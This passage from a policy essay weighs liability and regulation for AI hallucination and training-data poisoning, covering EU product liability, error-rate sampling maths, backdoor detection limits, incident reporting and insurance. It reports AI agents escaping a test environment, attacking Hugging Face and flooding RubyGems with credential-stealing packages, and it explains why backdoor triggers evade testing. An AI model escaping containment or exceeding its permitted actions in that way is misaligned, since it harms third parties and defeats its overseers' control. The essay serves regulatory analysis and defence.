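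A provider might also argue that a chatbot's answer is information rather than a product, since the preamble excludes information. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a claim by a newspaper reader who had followed a column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. It held that wrong advice alone did not make the printed newspaper defective. Software that generates wrong advice differs from a newspaper that prints it, because the fault lies in how the software works. Courts have yet to decide whether to treat a chatbot like the newspaper or like defective software.

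### When somebody has tampered with the model

If the law doesn't require fault, the victim of a false answer may not need to know whether the model hallucinated it or someone planted it. The Munich publishers, for example, had to show only the overview's statements about them.

The cause matters more in a negligence claim, where the victim normally has to prove what the defendant did wrong and that it led to the harm. Even proof that a model was poisoned wouldn't establish that the poison caused one particular answer. If poisoning only adds errors, then the share of errors due to it is

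share = (error rate with poison − error rate without) ÷ error rate with poison

Suppose a clean model would give a wrong answer about a medicine 5% of the time and a poisoned one 7% of the time. Only 2 in 7 of the poisoned model's wrong answers, about 29%, are due to the poison, which falls short of the usual US standard of "more likely than not". In Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire experiment, misleading posts raised the number of false answers from 1 to 15, so about 93% were due to the posts, which clearly meets the standard. But a victim would rarely have a clean copy of the model for comparison, and the provider holds the training data.

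The new directive helps here because it lets courts order disclosure and requires the victim to prove a defect rather than an attack. It also bars a manufacturer from reducing its liability because someone else contributed to the damage. Its preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. A provider whose model was defective because it had learned planted medical advice could therefore not reduce its liability by blaming the person who planted it.

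The provider might do better with the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, since a backdoor is so hard to find without its trigger. It would have to show more than that its own checks missed the defect, and a victim could reply that filters would have caught the poisoned data. Member states can also choose not to allow this defence.

Under US negligence law, a third party's crime can relieve a company of liability if the company couldn't have foreseen it. Large providers would have trouble arguing that they couldn't have foreseen data poisoning, because Anthropic and NIST have both published work on it.

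The obvious course is to sue the attacker, if they can be found. Breaking into a developer's systems to alter its data is a crime in most countries. Publishing false text on one's own website and waiting for a developer to collect it is less clearly illegal. If that text defames a person, its author is liable under ordinary defamation law. The Munich ruling suggests that Google might also be liable, because the court held it responsible for claims its AI had reformulated, even those that may have come from customer reviews.

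Many victims of a backdoor would be businesses, such as a software company whose coding assistant inserted a security flaw. The directive doesn't cover their lost income or damage to their business data, so they would depend on their contract with the provider. If they had downloaded an altered open-weight model from a stranger, they might have no contract. A company that builds such a model into a product it sells can be liable to injured consumers, even if the original developer released the model free of charge and outside any business.

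## How can systems be regulated when their failures are not well understood?

Regulators can regulate a failure they don't fully understand, but every kind of rule requires them to know something about it, such as how often it happens, where it can start or how much harm it can do. Tests can measure how often a system hallucinates in a particular use, but they can't show that a model hasn't been poisoned. Rules against poisoning therefore have to govern how developers work and what a compromised model could reach.

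### What testing can prove

Suppose a deployer picks 3,000 answers at random from real use, checks them all and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1%, the chance is about 5%, so the deployer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. In general, n answers without an error put the rate below roughly 3/n. But a service that gives ten million answers a day could still produce

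10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000

wrong answers every day. To get that limit down to ten a day, the deployer would have to check about three million answers and find no errors. The postgraduates who checked answers for Fan and colleagues needed about an hour for each. At that pace, even 3,000 answers would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

Most samples from current models will contain some errors. If 150 of the 3,000 answers are wrong, the deployer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is between about 4.2% and 5.8%. That is precise enough to compare two products or to write a limit into a contract. But a model with a low overall error rate can still have a high one on a dangerous topic. If only 30 of the 3,000 questions are about drug doses, answering all 30 correctly shows only that the error rate for doses is below about 10%. A regulator worried about doses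 needs a separate sample of dose questions.

The answers also have to come from real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, notes that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only after release. According to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*, some models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Sampling live answers largely avoids both problems, but it finds errors only after users have received them.

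This method doesn't work for backdoors. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a trigger of five tokens is one of

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

possible sequences. A tester who tried a billion of them every second would need more than 300 million years to try them all. Scanners do better than random guessing, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't give a regulator a limit like 0.1%, because nobody knows what share of all possible backdoors the scanner would catch.

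Sampling live answers can also fail to detect poisoning. A clean sample suggests that the trigger was rare during the sampling period, but an attacker could start using it the next day. Even a planted falsehood that needs no trigger is easy to miss. If one question in 100,000 concerns the medicine an attacker has chosen, a sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including such a question.

### What each kind of rule needs to know

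| Kind of rule | What the regulator must know | Hallucination | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limit | How often the failure happens | Works for a defined use | Covers only the attacks that testers try |
| Required method | What prevents the failure | No method works for every use | Works for a few known attacks |
| Required process | Where the failure can start | Useful, but hard to judge | Useful, but hard to judge |
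| Limit on use | How much harm the failure can do | Works, but gives up some benefits | Works even if nobody finds the backdoor |
| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident | Misses errors that nobody notices | Has to include attacks that did no harm |
| Independent audit | What evidence to ask for | Can repeat the provider's measurements | Can test defences but can't prove a model clean |
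| Liability and insurance | Who is responsible and what the harm cost | Works if victims notice the error | Cause is hard to prove, and losses may come all at once |

A performance limit for hallucination needs a minimum share of correct answers as well as a cap on wrong ones, so that a tool can't comply by declining almost every question. It would also have to specify the test questions, preferably a random sample of what customers ask. The regulator could then enforce the limit without knowing why the model hallucinates.

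The closest equivalent for poisoning is a test in which outsiders plant backdoors and the developer's defences must catch a set share of them, for example 95%. The result applies only to the attacks tested, and a real attacker can use a different one.

A regulator can require a particular method if it is known to work. Checksums, for example, stop the expired-domain attack on datasets built from lists of web addresses. But few defences against poisoning are this dependable.

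### Telling companies to plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, examine rules that require companies to plan how they will meet a public goal but let them choose the means. Their examples come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. A food company might have to work out where contamination could enter its production line and monitor those points. An AI developer could likewise identify each place where outsiders can get text into its training data, put a control there and record how well it works. The regulator could require this without knowing which page was poisoned or which attack to expect.

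This approach suits problems that companies understand better than regulators do, but it also gives companies a lot of freedom. In an earlier version of their paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) describe it as shifting discretion from the government to the company. They later concluded that regulators have to intervene at several stages of production and that it is often unclear what counts as "good management". The quality-management duties in the EU's AI Act raise the same difficulty.

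Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, find that such strategies can help the environment, but doubt that the results will be large or reliable enough for them to be the main form of environmental protection. There is even more reason for doubt with data poisoning, because an inspector can test a river to see whether a factory's plan is working but can't test a model for every possible backdoor. The nearest substitute is to plant harmless triggers and test whether the developer's controls catch them.

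### Limiting what a failure can do

The expected harm from a failure is

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average harm per failure

For a backdoor, nobody can reliably estimate the failure rate, but a regulator or deployer can still reduce the other two terms. If a coding agent has no access to customer records, no trigger can make it leak them. The same limit reduces the harm if the agent hallucinates a command.

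Limits like this work best when they apply to specific tasks and permissions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) criticises rules that treat whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk, because tasks within one field can differ more than the fields do. An insurer might use AI to decide claims or only to read scanned forms. A rule for all of insurance would burden the form-reading system, while an unrestricted agent in a supposedly low-risk field could do much more damage.

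Requiring a person to approve each answer also restricts how a system can be used, but it offers little protection against a backdoor that inserts a subtle security flaw into a thousand lines of code.

### Incident reports and audits

Regulators can learn from incident reports about failures that their tests missed, as long as the law makes clear what to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) describes a case in which the law was unclear. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, but it isn't clear that the law required this. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they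 aren't binding. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry for Ruby software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

A definition based on harm also leaves out a backdoor that a developer finds before anyone uses it. California's SB 53 has this gap because three of its four categories of reportable incident require physical harm. LawAI recommends adding near misses, as well as events that are easy to recognise, such as someone modifying an unreleased model's parameters without authorisation. A rule against unauthorised changes would cover a break-in but perhaps not a poisoned web page, because the developer itself changes the parameters when it trains on the page. Poisoning of this kind would have to be covered as a near miss.

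LawAI also wants California to be able to compel records and to require developers to preserve evidence for five years. An investigator looking for planted text would need both. SB 53 currently doesn't let officials share reports with other developers exposed to the same failure, even though several of them might have collected the same poisoned page.

Reports of individual errors are less useful for ordinary hallucination, because there are too many errors and most go unnoticed. Regulators would learn more by requiring providers to check samples of their models' output regularly and publish the results. Individual reports are still worthwhile when someone is injured.

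Companies have little reason to report failures if doing so only invites a fine. LawAI discusses one solution from aviation, where people who report incidents can be protected from sanctions. This makes particular sense for poisoning, because a developer that finds planted text is also a victim of the attack. But the protection shouldn't extend to compensation claims, or a company could avoid paying victims just by reporting its mistake.

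An independent auditor can repeat a provider's hallucination test with questions the provider hasn't seen. For poisoning, the auditor can inspect records of data sources and try to get harmless triggers past the filters, but can't certify that the model has no backdoor. The auditor needs enough access to do this work. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call for audit reports that disclose the auditor's access, methods and findings. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, none fully required independent risk assessments, although China, the EU and South Korea partly required them.

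Even a well-run audit needs a standard to measure against. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found few shared ways to measure how well safeguards work in practice. Two auditors could therefore examine the same filters and reasonably reach different conclusions.

### Liability and insurance

Liability requires the least advance knowledge of why a system fails. The court in Munich could order Google to stop making false claims without deciding why its model had made them. The threat of damages also encourages providers to look for the cheapest way to prevent errors, which they are usually better placed to find than a regulator. But this works only if victims discover the harm and can prove who is responsible, both of which are difficult when the cause is a backdoor.

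Insurance spreads the cost of failures that companies can't prevent. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often claims will occur, how large they will be and whether they will come at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing €100,000 in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing €1 million in total, and will almost never see more than 20.

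Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker triggers a backdoor in it at every company at once. The average cost is still €1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €100 million in the other. It would need far larger reserves, or it might refuse to cover poisoning. Hallucinations can also cause correlated losses, since different models sometimes invent the same software package, but many ordinary errors affect only one customer.

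For poisoning, even the 1% would be a guess, because there is no public record of confirmed attacks on commercial models from which to calculate a rate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that sound probabilities come either from similar past events, such as car accidents, or from a precise model, as in poker, and that AI risk has neither. This is a fair description of poisoning, but it is too pessimistic for hallucination in a fixed use, where a deployer can build up a record by checking samples.

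### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They could rely on evidence of the drugs' effects. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments to patients at random, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment even if nobody can explain how it works.

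Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate.

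These cases support judging AI by its results. If an unexplained model diagnosed a disease more accurately than an explainable one, banning unexplained models would leave some patients without the right treatment. The opposite argument is that doctors may make better decisions with a slightly less accurate model that they understand. Blackman, reviewing this debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained systems that act autonomously, but not against every unexplained medical AI.

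The comparison with medicines holds fairly well for hallucination when a model is used for a narrow task. A hospital could randomly assign some discharge summaries to doctors working with a language model and the rest to doctors working alone, then count the errors in the final versions. This would test the doctor and model together, including whether doctors notice the model's mistakes. It would also show whether using the model is better than current practice, which a hallucination rate alone can't show.

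A trial has to test the decision people will use the tool for. One neural network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital records because doctors typically sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. The prediction could be accurate for patients who received that care and still be dangerous if used to decide whom to send home.

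Language models also change much more often than medicines. A provider can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the old test results may then no longer apply. Repeating a large check by hand for every update would be expensive. Automated checkers could do part of the work, but someone would have to measure their mistakes too.

People also use chatbots for far more purposes than any trial could cover. Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, and they could approve a language model for a particular task, such as drafting discharge summaries. But that approval would provide little evidence about the same model's answers when a patient asks a general chatbot about chest pain.

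The comparison with drugs is weakest for poisoning because attackers adapt. A successful drug trial is useful evidence about future patients partly because no one is designing the disease to exploit gaps in the trial. An attacker can study how a model is tested and choose a trigger that the testers didn't try.

Contamination during drug manufacture is a closer parallel to data poisoning. Drug regulators inspect factories as well as reviewing trials, because testing a few tablets might miss the contaminated ones. AI regulators could likewise inspect how a developer collects and filters its data. Understanding how a model works also matters more here than it does for aspirin, because if behavioural tests can't rule out a backdoor, strong assurance would have to come from the model's training history or from an understanding of its parameters.

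### Should regulators wait for more evidence?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that "highly committal" AI policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks, as Casper and colleagues report. The best argument for this position is that a rule based on a poor understanding of a failure can be costly and still not work. If a law required a filter that new poisoning attacks already evade, developers would pay for it and customers would feel safer than they were. A limit based on a public benchmark could encourage developers to improve their scores without reducing errors in real use.

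Bommasani and a larger group published a revised version in July 2025. They want regulators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the harm AI adds to what existing technology already causes. For medical advice, that would mean comparing a chatbot's errors with those people make when they use a search engine. They also want governments to produce evidence instead of just waiting for it. They recommend testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, better monitoring of harm and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

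Casper and colleagues, responding to the 2024 version, warn that demands for more evidence can become an excuse for delay, citing industry campaigns over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They also argue that the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. Hallucination fits this pattern, since invented citations are much easier to count than real sources that a model has misrepresented.

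Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering models, reporting incidents, assessing risks and protecting whistleblowers.

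Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. This advice is especially relevant to data poisoning, since a developer that searches for backdoors may create evidence against itself, while one that doesn't search has nothing to disclose. Requiring every developer to search and keep records would remove the legal advantage of not searching.

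Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the drawbacks of process rules, which they describe as mostly extra paperwork. The record of environmental regulation suggests that the paperwork can also become a substitute for better results. Even if a company demands more evidence only to protect its profits, the rule it opposes might still be bad.

By July 2025 the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. The revised article acknowledges that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries exploited uncertainty. It also discloses several authors' company roles, after Casper and colleagues criticised the earlier version for omitting such ties. Both sides support disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting, but they still disagree about how much evidence governments need before restricting what companies can release.

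According to the law firm Wiggin, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the choice of when to regulate AI as an "evidence dilemma". Because AI develops faster than evidence about its risks, governments may adopt useless rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. This describes the problem well, but governments still have to decide which mistake to risk.

The dilemma is also much less serious for hallucination than for poisoning. Regulators already have plenty of evidence that models hallucinate, and they can require providers to measure how often it happens in a particular use. Waiting for more evidence about poisoning makes sense only if that evidence is likely to arrive. Regulators might learn very little from another five years without a confirmed attack unless they first require companies to look for poisoning.

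*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under deep uncertainty, finds some merit in the argument for leaving safety to the market but warns that delay has its own risks. Competition can help with hallucination, because customers can compare error rates and switch products. It helps much less with poisoning, because customers can't tell which model has the cleaner training data.

### Resilience and existing law

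Narayanan and Kapoor would focus mainly on resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. They agree with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens that rules based on predicting risks before deployment are poorly suited to AI. They think liability works better, but that it is limited by uncertainty about causes and can discourage useful development. They favour measures that would help however AI develops, such as research funding, early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

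The best argument against putting every duty on the model's developer is that the developer can't know all the ways people will use it. A hospital knows who will read a summary and what could happen if it is wrong, and a law firm knows which citations will go to court. Both already have duties of care, so lawmakers may not need a new rule about models to make them check the model's output. Resilience also helps against poisoning, because a company that keeps backups, isolates its agents and can switch to another model will suffer less from a backdoor, even if nobody predicted it.

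The journalist Derek Thompson argues that because AI's risks can surprise even its developers, extraordinary government powers are justified, including bans on releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible or bypasses normal lawmaking.

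Kapoor and Narayanan focus mainly on misuse, such as cyberattacks, but their test also works for hallucination and poisoning. A law that made sellers of legal research tools measure and disclose their error rates would be quite ordinary, because it would address a demonstrated harm, apply to the companies responsible and pass through a legislature. A ban on all open-weight models because someone might plant a backdoor in one would need a much stronger justification. A review in Jotwell likewise argues that the case for treating AI as a normal technology does not extend to laws against its present harms, such as misinformation.

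Resilience has a serious weakness, however, because people can't recover from harm they haven't noticed. A patient may never learn that a chatbot's answer was wrong, and a planted flaw in a program may go unnoticed for years. If the law relied only on deployers' existing duties, it would also leave the prevention of poisoning to companies that have no access to the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies.

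Some duties must therefore fall on model developers, but governments don't need to settle every dispute about risk before imposing them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest "if-then" rules, which specify in advance how a government will respond to particular evidence. For example, if more than 2% of the answers in a checked sample from a legal research tool were wrong, the provider would have to withdraw it from that use until it improved. If a harmless trigger that an auditor had planted in the training data still worked in the finished model, the developer would have to fix its data controls before releasing the next one. People who expect few failures could accept such rules because they would expect little burden from them. The poisoning rule would still miss an attack that got past the filters in a way the auditor hadn't tried.
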